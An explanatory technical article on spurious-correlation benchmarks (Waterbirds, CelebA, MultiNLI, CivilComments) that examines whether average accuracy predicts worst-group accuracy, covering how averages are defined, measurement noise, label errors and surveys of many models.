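# Worst-group versus average accuracy on spurious-correlation benchmarks

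## The four benchmarks and the accuracy-on-the-line claim

Waterbirds is a benchmark that tests whether image classifiers can tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training images appear over water, so the background is a good guide to the label. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports that a classifier trained in the standard way had an average accuracy of 97.3%. Its accuracy was 99.3% on landbirds shown against land but 72.6% on waterbirds shown against land, because it had come to depend on the background.

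Researchers have built or adapted several benchmarks to study this kind of failure, and they usually report each model's average accuracy and its accuracy on the group where it does worst. Developers mostly choose between models by average accuracy, so it matters whether the two rise together. A well-known finding from 2021 is that a model's accuracy on familiar data predicts its accuracy on unfamiliar data quite closely. If average accuracy predicted worst-group accuracy in the same way, the model with the best average would also be the safest choice for the worst group.

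### Groups, worst-group accuracy and standard training

A *spurious attribute* is a property of the input that correlates with the label in training but does not determine it. The *core feature* is the part of the input that determines the label. In Waterbirds, the background is the spurious attribute and the bird is the core feature. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) define a spurious feature causally, as one that predicts the label without being causally related to it.

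A *group* is the set of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute. Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds give four groups. In the *majority groups* the attribute agrees with its usual label (waterbirds on water, landbirds on land), and in the *minority groups* it does not. *Worst-group accuracy*, or WGA, is the lowest test accuracy over all groups. For a classifier $f$ and a set of groups $\mathcal{G}$,

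$$\mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} P\big(f(x) = y \mid g\big).$$

Standard training is called *empirical risk minimization*, or ERM. It searches for the model that minimizes the average loss over the $n$ training examples, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$, where the loss $\ell$ is a penalty for a wrong or unsure prediction. This objective does not take groups into account. In the Waterbirds training set, 4,555 of 4,795 images have the expected background, so a rule that used only the background would be right on 95% of the images but wrong on every image in the minority groups. Average accuracy is a poor measure of this failure. Liu and colleagues' 97.3% average weights each group by its share of the training set, which is one of several conventions. With that weighting, their classifier's accuracy on waterbirds on land could have fallen from 72.6% to zero while its average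 accuracy fell by less than one point.

### The four benchmarks

**Waterbirds.** Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made this dataset out of two older ones. They cut each bird out of its photograph in the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection and pasted it onto a scene from the Places collection: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. Albatrosses, gulls, pelicans, mallards and their like count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. In training, 95% of each kind of bird sits on the matching background. *ExMap* (2024), a later paper on group robustness, lists the resulting counts: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. (The table in Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*,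 has the same four numbers with the names interchanged, so that the 56 appear there as landbirds on water.)

In the test set, Sagawa and colleagues instead divided each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure accuracy on. They could do this only because they were constructing the images themselves. Waterbirds is still in use, for instance in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025).

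**CelebA** is a large collection of celebrity portraits with annotations for many traits. Sagawa and colleagues used blond hair as the label and gender, annotated as male or female, as the spurious attribute. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. By the counts of Idrissi and colleagues, 2% of the men and 24% of the women are blond, so gender nearly determines the label for men but not for women. The classifier that Liu and colleagues trained was correct on 99.3% of non-blond men but only 47.2% of blond men. It also did somewhat worse on blond women (89.1%) than on non-blond women (95.1%), even though blond hair is correlated with being female in this dataset. Blond people appear in only 15% of the training images, which probably explains some of the lower accuracy on them.

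**MultiNLI.** Each example is a pair of sentences, and the model must decide whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Crowdworkers wrote the second sentence of each pair, and they used negation words far more often in contradictions than in the other sentences. Sagawa and colleagues therefore used the presence of *nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing* in the second sentence as the spurious attribute. Three labels and two attribute values give six groups. Among training pairs, 76% of those with one of these words are contradictions, compared with 30% of those without. Only about 7% of the pairs contain such a word.

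The smallest group, entailment with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs. Liu and colleagues measured 80.4% accuracy on this group but 67.9% on neutral pairs with a negation word, which are slightly more common, so group size is at best a rough guide to difficulty. Sagawa and colleagues had to make their own test set because the official one can only be scored through a competition leaderboard, which doesn't show accuracy by group. They pooled the public data, reshuffled it and set aside 30% for testing.

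In **CivilComments**, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic, and the spurious attribute is the mention of a demographic identity. Papers form the groups in two ways, so a worst-group figure means little unless the reader knows which groups were used. Liu and colleagues crossed eight identities (male, female, White, Black, LGBTQ, Muslim, Christian, other religion) with the two labels. This gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention more than one identity. The coarse version records only whether a comment mentions any of the eight, which gives four groups that do not overlap. Idrissi and colleagues used it to train one of their methods, and Izmailov and colleagues used it for evaluation too. Its smallest group, toxic comments without any identity mention, has 12,731 of the 269,038 training comments. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023)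 used a smaller set of 148,304 training comments, with 1,003 in the smallest group.

The last two columns of the table give the accuracies that Liu and colleagues measured for ERM. Their CivilComments figure is for the 16 overlapping groups.

| Benchmark | Task | Spurious attribute | Groups | Smallest training group | Average accuracy | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4 | Waterbirds on land: 56 of 4,795 (1.2%) | 97.3% | 72.6% |
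| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 4 | Blond men: 1,387 of 162,770 (0.9%) | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | Negation word in the second sentence | 6 | Entailment with negation: 1,521 of 206,175 (0.7%) | 82.4% | 67.9% |
| CivilComments | Toxic or non-toxic | Mention of a demographic identity | 4 (coarse) or 16 (overlapping) | Coarse version, toxic without a mention: 12,731 of 269,038 (4.7%) | 92.6% | 57.4% |

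The attribute and the label are much more strongly associated in Waterbirds than in the other three benchmarks. Yang and colleagues measure this association by normalized mutual information, $2I(A;Y)/(H(A)+H(Y))$, where $I$ is the information that attribute $A$ and label $Y$ share and $H$ is the uncertainty in each alone. The value is 0 when the attribute gives no information about the label and 1 when each determines the other. For the training counts that Idrissi and colleagues list, it is about 0.67 for Waterbirds, 0.11 for CelebA, 0.04 for MultiNLI and 0.02 for the coarse CivilComments.

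Of the four benchmarks, Yang and colleagues count only Waterbirds and CelebA as cases of spurious correlation. They classify MultiNLI as a case of attribute imbalance, meaning that some attribute values are much rarer than others, and CivilComments as a case of both attribute and class imbalance. Other authors use all four as spurious-correlation benchmarks. A result on Waterbirds may not carry over to the text benchmarks, where a rare label or a hard group could lower the worst-group score as much as a misleading cue.

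### Accuracy on the line

*In-distribution* accuracy is accuracy on new data drawn in the same way as the training data. *Out-of-distribution* accuracy is accuracy on data drawn differently, such as photographs from other cameras or tissue samples from another hospital. Classical theory says rather little about how the two relate. Its guarantees have the form

$$|\mathrm{acc}_D(f) - \mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D, D'),$$

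where $D$ is the training distribution, $D'$ the shifted one and $d$ a distance between them. When the distance is large, the bound leaves room for two models with the same in-distribution accuracy to do very differently after the shift.

Experiments had turned up something more orderly. Several teams rebuilt the test sets of popular benchmarks by repeating the original collection procedure. Models lost accuracy on the new sets, but their new scores were an almost perfect linear function of their old ones. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, set out to learn how far this pattern extends. For each pair of distributions they followed three steps:

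1. Train many models on data from $D$, independently of one another, with different architectures, training set sizes, random seeds and optimization algorithms.
2. Evaluate every model on two test sets, one from $D$ and one from $D'$.
3. Plot each model as a point, with in-distribution accuracy on one axis and out-of-distribution accuracy on the other, and look for a trend.

The axes use the *probit scale*, which replaces an accuracy with $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds becomes 1.93, and the 72.6% accuracy on waterbirds on land becomes 0.60. The scale stretches the region near 100%, where raw accuracies are close together, so a rise from 90% to 95% covers almost three times the distance of a rise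 from 50% to 55%. It also has no upper limit, so a straight line can continue as accuracy approaches 100%. Miller and colleagues found that their trends were much more precise on the probit scale, or on the similar logit scale, than on raw accuracy.

Models that fall on a line on these axes can still lose accuracy under the shift, but the line lets us predict the loss from their in-distribution accuracy. As an invented example, suppose the line has slope 1 and sits half a unit below the diagonal. A model with 84.1% in-distribution accuracy would then score 69.1% on the shifted data, and a model with 97.7% would score 93.3%.

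The study covered more than 3,000 trained models and 100,000 test-set evaluations. The models ranged from nearest neighbors, random forests and kernel machines to convolutional networks and vision transformers. The table shows the fit for some of the shifts. R-squared is the share of variation in out-of-distribution scores that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

| Training data | Shifted test data | R-squared | Models |
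|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images, ten classes) | CIFAR-10.1, a rebuilt test set | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, images from a different source | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with altered brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet (web photographs) | ImageNet-V2, a rebuilt test set | 0.996 | 219 |
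| YCB-Objects (rendered objects, pose estimation) | The same objects with other lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| FMoW-WILDS (satellite images) | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |

Miller and colleagues then varied one thing at a time on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. They changed the hyperparameters that control model size, regularization and optimization, trained on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the training data, and evaluated each network after every epoch (a full pass through the training set). The points stayed on the same line each time, with an R-squared of 0.99. Training longer moves a model along this line. The same checks on four other shifts, including the satellite images, gave the same result.

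From these results they drew a conjecture, which is narrower than the slogan "accuracy on the line" might suggest. For particular shifts, such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, and for models that come from ERM on the training distribution alone, they proposed that

$$\big|\,\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f) - \Phi\big(\text{slope}\cdot\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D(f)) + \text{offset}\big)\big| \le 0.01.$$

The line should predict shifted accuracy to within one percentage point. Where it does, the model with the best ordinary test accuracy is the one to choose for the shifted data. The line is also a baseline for robustness methods. They have to put a model above the line, because improving ordinary accuracy is enough to move a model up along it.

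### The exceptions

Miller and colleagues found in their own experiments that not all shifts show a linear trend. The starkest counterexample is Camelyon17-WILDS, where a model must detect tumor tissue in samples from a hospital not included in the training set. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

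Adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images also broke the linear pattern, with an R-squared of 0.44. When the researchers gave the noise the same covariance as the images, R-squared rose to 0.93, consistent with the line they had derived from a simple Gaussian model. So two shifts that both add noise can behave quite differently, and it is hard to tell by inspection which shifts will produce a line.

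On iWildCam-WILDS, where the test images are wildlife photographs from new camera locations, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed one trend, with an R-squared of 0.881, and networks trained from scratch followed another, much looser one, at 0.536. Splitting the same data differently into training and test sets also weakened the correlation. On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set and the satellite images, however, fine-tuned networks followed the same line as those trained from scratch. ImageNet models that classified CIFAR-10 images without any training on CIFAR-10 did not follow that line, and their accuracies on the two CIFAR-10 test sets were closer to equal.

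Adversarial shifts, in which someone alters the inputs to fool the model, were already a known exception. ERM models usually have almost no accuracy on such inputs, however well they do otherwise, while several special training methods achieve moderate accuracy.

### A minority group as the shifted distribution

That study included none of the four benchmarks described above, but they fit its framework. Sagawa and colleagues treat the training distribution as a mixture of groups, $P = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g$, where $\alpha_g$ is the share of group $g$, and they let the test distribution be any other mixture of the same groups. A model's accuracy is lowest on the mixture that contains only its worst group. WGA is therefore out-of-distribution accuracy under the worst possible shift in group shares.

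There are reasons to doubt that the line holds after this step. On a rebuilt test set, whatever helps a model with the old images seems to help with the new ones too. But on Waterbirds, relying on the background helps with 95% of the training distribution and hurts on the rest, so it could raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its worst-group accuracy. The worst group can also differ from model to model, whereas Miller and colleagues tested every model on the same shifted data.

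In published Waterbirds results, a classifier trained by Liu and colleagues and an ERM network trained by Sagawa and colleagues both had 97.3% average accuracy, but their worst-group accuracies were 72.6% and 60.0%. If worst-group accuracy followed a line when plotted against average accuracy, the two models should have had nearly the same worst-group accuracy. The pair is weak evidence against this, because Liu and colleagues tuned their classifier for worst-group accuracy on validation data, while Sagawa and colleagues trained theirs to convergence with default settings. Many more models are needed to determine whether they still fall on a line when a minority group replaces the shifted distribution.

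## How average accuracy is defined and why it matters

Published average accuracies for ERM classifiers on Waterbirds differ by more than ten points. Sagawa and colleagues report 97.3% and Yang and colleagues report 84.1%, although Yang and colleagues' classifier did better on its worst group (69.1% against 60.0%). Both teams fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, but they computed the average differently, which probably explains most of the gap. Anyone who plotted both results together would see average accuracy fall as worst-group accuracy rises, and might mistake this for a real trade-off.

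### Three averages

Let $a_g$ be a model's accuracy on the test examples of group $g$, and let $n_g$ be the number of examples in that group. Three averages are in use:

$$A_{\text{train}} = \sum_g \frac{n_g^{\text{train}}}{n^{\text{train}}}\,a_g, \qquad A_{\text{raw}} = \sum_g \frac{n_g^{\text{test}}}{n^{\text{test}}}\,a_g, \qquad A_{\text{bal}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_g a_g.$$

Average accuracy can be defined in three ways, which use the same group accuracies and differ only in the weights. The *training-weighted average* weights each group by its share of the training data. The *raw test average* is the share of all test examples that the model classifies correctly. *Group-balanced accuracy*, which Yang and colleagues call adjusted accuracy, weights every group equally.

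If the test set is a random draw from the same source as the training set, the first two are nearly the same. On Waterbirds they differ, because Sagawa and colleagues skewed the backgrounds in the training set and balanced them in the test set. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background in the test set. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training images and 22% of the test images, so nearly all the difference between the two sets is in the backgrounds.

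Sagawa and colleagues measure accuracy separately in each test group, then average the results, weighting each group by its share of the training data. Izmailov and colleagues do the same and explain in a footnote that this mean represents in-distribution generalization, which is the quantity on the horizontal axis of Miller and colleagues' plots. The raw test average on Waterbirds instead measures accuracy under distribution shift, because the background gives no information about the label in the test set. A plot of worst-group accuracy against the raw average therefore compares two out-of-distribution accuracies.

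### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has the accuracies in the second column below. The other columns give the weight of each group under each definition.

| Group | Accuracy | Training-weighted | Raw test | Group-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99% | 73.0% | 38.9% | 25% |
| Landbirds on water | 80% | 3.8% | 38.9% | 25% |
| Waterbirds on land | 60% | 1.2% | 11.1% | 25% |
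| Waterbirds on water | 95% | 22.0% | 11.1% | 25% |
| **Average** | | **96.9%** | **86.8%** | **83.5%** |
| Change if the worst group gains one point | | +0.01 | +0.11 | +0.25 |

If accuracy on images of waterbirds on land went from 60% to 100%, the training-weighted average would rise by less than half a point, the raw test average by 4.4 points, and group-balanced accuracy by 10 points.

The two minority groups together have 5% of the weight in the training-weighted average and 50% in both the raw test average and group-balanced accuracy, so the averages can move in opposite directions. Suppose a second classifier relies less on the background than the first. It loses 0.5 points on landbirds on land and 2 points on waterbirds on water, but gains 8 points on landbirds on water and 15 on waterbirds on land. This raises WGA to 75%. The training-weighted average falls from 96.9% to 96.6%, while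 the raw test average rises from 86.8% to 91.2% and group-balanced accuracy from 83.5% to 88.6%. In this example, whether average accuracy rises or falls as WGA improves depends only on the choice of weights.

Published results show a similar pattern. Sagawa et al. and Yang et al. both compared ERM with group DRO, a training method that minimizes the loss of the group with the highest loss. Group DRO raised WGA in every case below.

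| Benchmark | Source | Average used | ERM average | Group DRO average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Sagawa and colleagues | Training-weighted | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| Waterbirds | Yang and colleagues | Raw test | 84.1% | 88.8% |
| CelebA | Sagawa and colleagues | Training-weighted | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | Yang and colleagues | Raw test | 95.1% | 91.4% |

On Waterbirds, group DRO seems to lower average accuracy by 3.5 points in one paper and raise it by 4.7 in the other. The two teams also tuned their models differently, so the definition may not explain the whole difference. But on CelebA, where the two definitions give nearly the same average, group DRO lowers average accuracy in both papers.

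### Why the choice matters less on CelebA

CelebA's groups have similar shares in each part of its official split. Blond men are 0.85% of the training images and 0.90% of the test images. The largest change is for non-blond women, whose share rises from 44% to 49%. Weighting the group accuracies of Liu and colleagues' ERM classifier by the training shares gives an average of 95.6%, and weighting them by the test shares gives 95.5%.

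Group-balanced accuracy for the same classifier is only 82.7%, so this third definition matters on CelebA too. Yang and colleagues report both raw and group-balanced averages. For ERM, these are 95.1% and 86.9% on CelebA, 85.4% and 77.7% on CivilComments, and 80.9% and 79.7% on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds they are only a point apart, at 84.1% and 83.1%, because the raw average there already gives half its weight to the minority groups.

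The MultiNLI split is random, so the training-weighted and raw averages should agree closely there too. In the version of CivilComments with overlapping groups, the group shares do not add up to one, so a training-weighted average would need a further convention.

### What recent papers report

Papers still differ in how they define average accuracy. Phan, Wilson and Lei (2024), in *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness*, specify the training-weighted average in their problem statement. They note that the groups with the most training data dominate this average, and they also report the unweighted group mean. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, use the raw average over all samples, which they call "empirical accuracy". They warn that it overestimates how well a model generalizes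 when the test split has the same spurious correlation as the training data. This warning would not apply to the standard Waterbirds test set, which does not have that correlation.

*HSFM* (2026), a paper on another robustness method, adds CelebA\*, a variant of CelebA with 100 test images per group. Because the groups are the same size, the raw average accuracy on CelebA\* equals the group-balanced accuracy. Readers could easily mistake CelebA\* averages for ordinary CelebA averages, which put 87% of their weight on people who are not blond.

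Most of these definitions are easy to miss. Sagawa and colleagues explain theirs in an appendix and Izmailov and colleagues in a footnote, while the number appears in the results tables only as "average" or "mean" accuracy. For Waterbirds, readers can roughly check which definition was used. An ERM average of about 97% with a worst-group accuracy of 60 to 75% is almost certainly weighted by the training set's group proportions. If it were weighted by the test set's proportions, a model that scores 70% on waterbirds on land could reach 97% only by getting nearly everything else right, including the landbirds on water.

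### The worst group is part of the average

An average that includes the worst group will correlate with it to some extent even if the other groups have nothing to do with it. Write the average as $A = wW + (1-w)R$, where $W$ is the accuracy of the worst group, $w$ its weight, and $R$ the weighted average of the remaining groups. Assume that the same group is worst for every model, that $W$ and $R$ are uncorrelated across models, and that the standard deviation of $W$ is $k$ times that of $R$. Then the correlation between $A$ and $W$ is

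$$r = \frac{wk}{\sqrt{w^2k^2 + (1-w)^2}}.$$

The table gives the result for $k=1$ and $k=3$. The $k=3$ case is probably closer to real collections of models, since WGA tends to vary more than accuracy on the other groups.

| Average | Weight of worst group | $r$ if $k=1$ | $r$ if $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, training-weighted | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Waterbirds, raw test | 0.111 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
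| CelebA, raw test | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Either, group-balanced | 0.250 | 0.32 | 0.71 |

A straight line fitted to group-balanced accuracy with $k=3$ would account for half of the variance in WGA, even though the other three groups are assumed to carry no information about it. The effect is negligible with the training-weighted average, so a strong correlation means much more when the plot uses training-weighted accuracy. Yang and colleagues use group-balanced accuracy in one of the many-model plots covered in the next section.

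In practice $W$ and $R$ will be correlated. Better features should raise both, and on Waterbirds the raw and balanced averages also give a lot of weight to landbirds on water, the other group that a background-reliant model gets wrong. That correlation is evidence that accuracies on the two minority groups move together, not that in-distribution accuracy predicts either of them. To avoid the problem, a researcher can plot WGA against the training-weighted average or leave the worst group out of the average.

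### How precisely can WGA be measured?

The worst group is usually small, and its accuracy is correspondingly noisy. If a group has $n$ test examples and the model's true accuracy on such examples is $a$, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

CelebA has 180 blond men in its test set, so a single photograph changes worst-group accuracy by 0.56 points. Sagawa and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 47.8% for ERM on CelebA with a standard error of 3.7 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 40% to 55%. For Waterbirds, which has 642 waterbirds on land in its test set, they report 63.7% with a standard error of 1.9 points. The standard errors for their average accuracies are only 0.2 points. At a true worst-group accuracy of 90%, the standard errors fall to 2.2 points for CelebA and 1.2 for Waterbirds, but many comparisons between robust methods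 involve differences of that size.

Miller and colleagues conjectured that a line predicts shifted accuracy to within one percentage point. Measuring a single model's accuracy that precisely (a 95% interval of plus or minus one point, for an accuracy near 50%) would take about 9,600 test images from the group, and CelebA has less than a fiftieth of that number.

Comparisons between models are more precise than these figures suggest, because every model is tested on the same images. If the 180 photographs happen to be unusually hard, all the scores drop together, which shifts a line fitted to them more than it scatters the points around it. Suppose two models each get about half of the blond men right, and on 18 of the 180 images only one of the two is correct. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then about 2.4 points, compared with 5.3 if each model had its own random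 sample of images.

Training also adds noise. Yang and colleagues retrained each selected configuration with three random seeds and reported the standard deviation, which for the WGA of ERM is 4.7 points on Waterbirds and 1.5 on CelebA. The Waterbirds figure is more than twice the sampling error, so one training run there is weak evidence about a method. The CelebA figure leaves out the sampling error, which is about 3.6 points at that accuracy, because all three runs were tested on the same 180 photographs.

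Validation sets are often smaller still, and researchers use them to choose hyperparameters and stopping points. The usual Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, because Sagawa and colleagues balanced its backgrounds too. They remark that a skewed validation set would make tuning for WGA noisier. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses a version of the dataset with a skewed validation set. It has only 13 waterbirds on land, so each image changes the group's accuracy by 7.7 points, and at 60% accuracy the standard error is almost 14 points. Its training counts also differ slightly from the usual ones (3,486 landbirds on land instead of 3,498, and 1,069 waterbirds on water instead of 1,057). Both versions have 1,379 waterbirds in training and validation combined, so they seem to differ in their splits and background assignments rather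 than their labels. Still, two papers that report "Waterbirds" results may have selected their models under quite different conditions. Delzer and Bender deliberately kept the correlation in their validation data and found that the scarcity of minority examples made model selection unreliable.

### The minimum is biased downward

WGA has a further problem that ordinary accuracy doesn't have. It is the minimum of several noisy measurements, and the minimum tends to pick out a group whose measurement came out too low. If $\hat a_g$ is the measured accuracy of group $g$ and $a_g$ the true one, then

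$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_g \hat a_g\big] \le \min_g a_g.$$

The bias depends on how close the groups' accuracies are. For a typical ERM model it is practically zero. In the worked example above, the worst group is 20 points below the next one, about ten times the standard error, so noise will almost never change which group is worst.

For a model that does about equally well on all groups, the bias is not negligible. When two groups have the same true accuracy and independent, roughly normal errors with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the expected minimum lies below the true value by

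$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{2\pi}}.$$

If both waterbird groups have a true accuracy of 90% and the landbird groups are well above that, measured WGA will on average be 0.7 points too low. If blond men and blond women in CelebA both have a true accuracy of 90%, measured WGA will on average be 0.9 points too low. On the CelebA variant in *HSFM*, where each test group has 100 images, a model with a true accuracy of 90% on all four groups would have an expected measured WGA of about 87%.

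The bias therefore lowers the measured WGA of robust models but not that of ERM. A method that equalizes accuracy across groups loses up to about one percentage point on the standard test sets, so the highest points on a plot of WGA against average accuracy will be slightly too low. The bias also grows with the number of groups. For equally accurate groups of equal size with independent errors, the expected shortfall is 1.0 standard errors with four groups and 1.8 with sixteen.

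### Label errors

Some of the test labels are wrong, and for Waterbirds the likely cause is a text search. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) includes a list that marks bird species from the Caltech-UCSD collection as "water" or "land", and it marks Eastern Towhee, Western Meadowlark and Western Wood Pewee as water. All three are landbirds, and none belongs to the families that Sagawa and colleagues count as waterbirds. Terns are among those families, and "Eastern" and "Western" both contain "tern", so a program that searched the species names for "tern" would have marked these three birds as water too.

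The image counts suggest that the standard Waterbirds labels have the same mistake. The Caltech-UCSD training data has about 30 photographs of each species, so 1,379 waterbird photographs correspond to 46 species, but Sagawa and colleagues' description fits only 43 species in the collection.

If so, roughly 90 of the 1,284 test images labeled "waterbird" show landbirds, about 45 of them on land backgrounds. A classifier that always recognized the real type of bird would score only about 93% on the group labeled "waterbird" with land backgrounds. A network can score higher because the training set contains the same mistake, so it can learn to classify meadowlarks as waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 97% on Waterbirds. Above about 93%, a higher score may partly measure how well a model has learned the labeling errors.

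The labeling errors in CelebA look less systematic. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) tests a training method, MARG-CTRL, that was perfect on synthetic tasks but reached only 89% worst-group accuracy on CelebA. When the researchers investigated, they found photographs of blond people labeled "non-blond".

Errors in that direction put blond men into the non-blond group, which has 7,535 test images, so they barely affect that group's accuracy. They could do more harm in training. If 1% of the 66,874 training images of men labeled "non-blond" showed blond men, the model would train on about 670 mislabeled images of blond men, compared with 1,387 images of men labeled "blond". Errors in the other direction, where dark-haired men are labeled "blond", would lower the measured WGA directly. Izmailov and colleagues' best CelebA model has a WGA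 of 92%. If blond men are its worst group, it makes about 14 mistakes on that group's 180 test images, and five mislabeled dark-haired men would account for about a third of them.

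## Surveys of many image models

Researchers have trained many image classifiers and plotted each model's worst-group accuracy against its average accuracy. On satellite images, the points lie close to a line. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the two accuracies also rise together overall, but this trend does not hold among weak models on Waterbirds or the strongest models on CelebA.

### Satellite images

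In FMoW-WILDS, models classify satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. The training images came from 2002 to 2013, and the shifted score was accuracy on the worst region in images from 2016 to 2018. Miller and colleagues found a line on this shift, among others, with an R-squared of 0.984 across 162 models. So worst-group accuracy can follow a line even though the worst region may differ between models.

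This dataset is an easier case because its groups are regions rather than pairs of label and attribute. In the version that Izmailov and colleagues used, Europe supplies 45% of the training images, and Africa and Oceania supply about 2% each, so ERM gives little weight to those two. But errors on the small regions do little to improve accuracy elsewhere. Learning to recognize European airports probably helps with African ones too, whereas relying on the background in Waterbirds raises accuracy on some groups and lowers it on others.

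Izmailov and colleagues want a classifier that ignores the spurious attribute on Waterbirds and CelebA, but on FMoW, a satellite image dataset, they only want one that does well in the small regions. The FMoW result is good evidence that small groups, or taking the minimum across groups, are not enough to break the linear relationship between average and worst-group accuracy, but it doesn't test the effect of a misleading cue.

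### 78 models on Waterbirds and CelebA

Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA, 40 on FMoW, and 40 on CXR-14, a collection of chest X-rays. The architectures include AlexNet and VGG, two older convolutional networks; ResNets of several sizes; vision transformers; and ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022. Most models were pretrained on ImageNet, either the usual version with 1,000 classes or a larger one with about 22,000. The researchers fine-tuned all the models with ERM and plotted WGA against the training-weighted average.

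The X-ray task is to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Many of the positive images show a chest drain used to treat the condition, so a model can detect the drain instead of the disease. Only about 5% of the images are positive, so the researchers replaced accuracy with AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive image above a random negative one. They computed AUC separately for positive images with and without a drain and took the lower value as the worst-group score.

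The table gives the straight-line fits from the researchers' plots, which show R-squared to one decimal place. Slopes are in points of worst-group score per point of average score. The last two columns give the fits after the researchers retrained each network's last layer.

| Dataset | Models | Slope | R-squared | Slope, last layer retrained | R-squared, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
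| FMoW | 40 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| CXR-14 (AUC) | 40 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Waterbirds | 78 | 8.3 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| CelebA | 78 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 1.0 |

Before retraining, a line fits the Waterbirds and CelebA results as well as it fits the FMoW results, judging by R-squared alone. But Izmailov and colleagues call the relation linear only for FMoW. They describe it as roughly linear for the X-ray data and write that it does not appear entirely linear on Waterbirds and CelebA.

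On Waterbirds, many models have a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of about 20%, and among these, WGA correlates little with average accuracy. A probit scale can straighten a curve, but it would not change this, because models with the same WGA are at the same height on any scale. One possible explanation is that weak models improve first by getting better at recognizing backgrounds, which can raise average accuracy considerably without improving accuracy on waterbirds on land. The survey did not test this explanation.

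On CelebA, the trend does not hold among the models with the highest WGA, between 40% and 50%. A ResNet-101 pretrained on the 1,000-class ImageNet had the best WGA in the collection, 51%, and an average accuracy of 95.45%. ConvNeXt XLarge, the largest ConvNeXt model, had a higher average accuracy of 96.2% but a lower WGA.

That one pair is weak evidence, though. With a slope of 3.9, a model with 0.75 points higher average accuracy would be expected to have a WGA about three points higher, a difference of about five of the 180 photographs of blond men in the test set. The ResNet-101 is also the best of 78 models on a noisy measure, so luck probably contributed to its score. The lack of a trend across the top models is better evidence than the ranking of any two.

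The fit is also looser than the R-squared values suggest. WGA on Waterbirds ranged from roughly 20% to 89%. If its standard deviation across the models was 20 points (a guess from that range), an R-squared of 0.9 leaves a typical error of about six points, whereas Miller and colleagues conjectured an error of at most one. The steep slope also magnifies errors in average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues' standard error for average accuracy on Waterbirds was 0.2 points, which becomes an error of 1.7 points in the predicted WGA when multiplied by the slope of 8.3.

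Still, the overall upward trend is real. Waterbirds on land account for only 0.1 points of each one-point rise in the training-weighted average, and blond men on CelebA for about 0.03 points. Models with better averages were therefore mostly better on several groups at once.

The X-ray fit is much weaker evidence. The overall AUC is a weighted average of the two group AUCs, and 204 of the 504 positive images in the validation set show no drain. A worst group with 40% of the weight and three times the spread of the other group would produce an R-squared of 0.8, higher than the observed 0.7, even if the two groups' scores were unrelated.

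### The same models with a new last layer

Izmailov and colleagues then applied deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers from each group. They plotted each model's worst-group accuracy after DFR against its original average accuracy. On Waterbirds and CelebA, R-squared rose to 1.0 (rounded), and the models with the highest original average accuracy now also had the highest worst-group accuracy.

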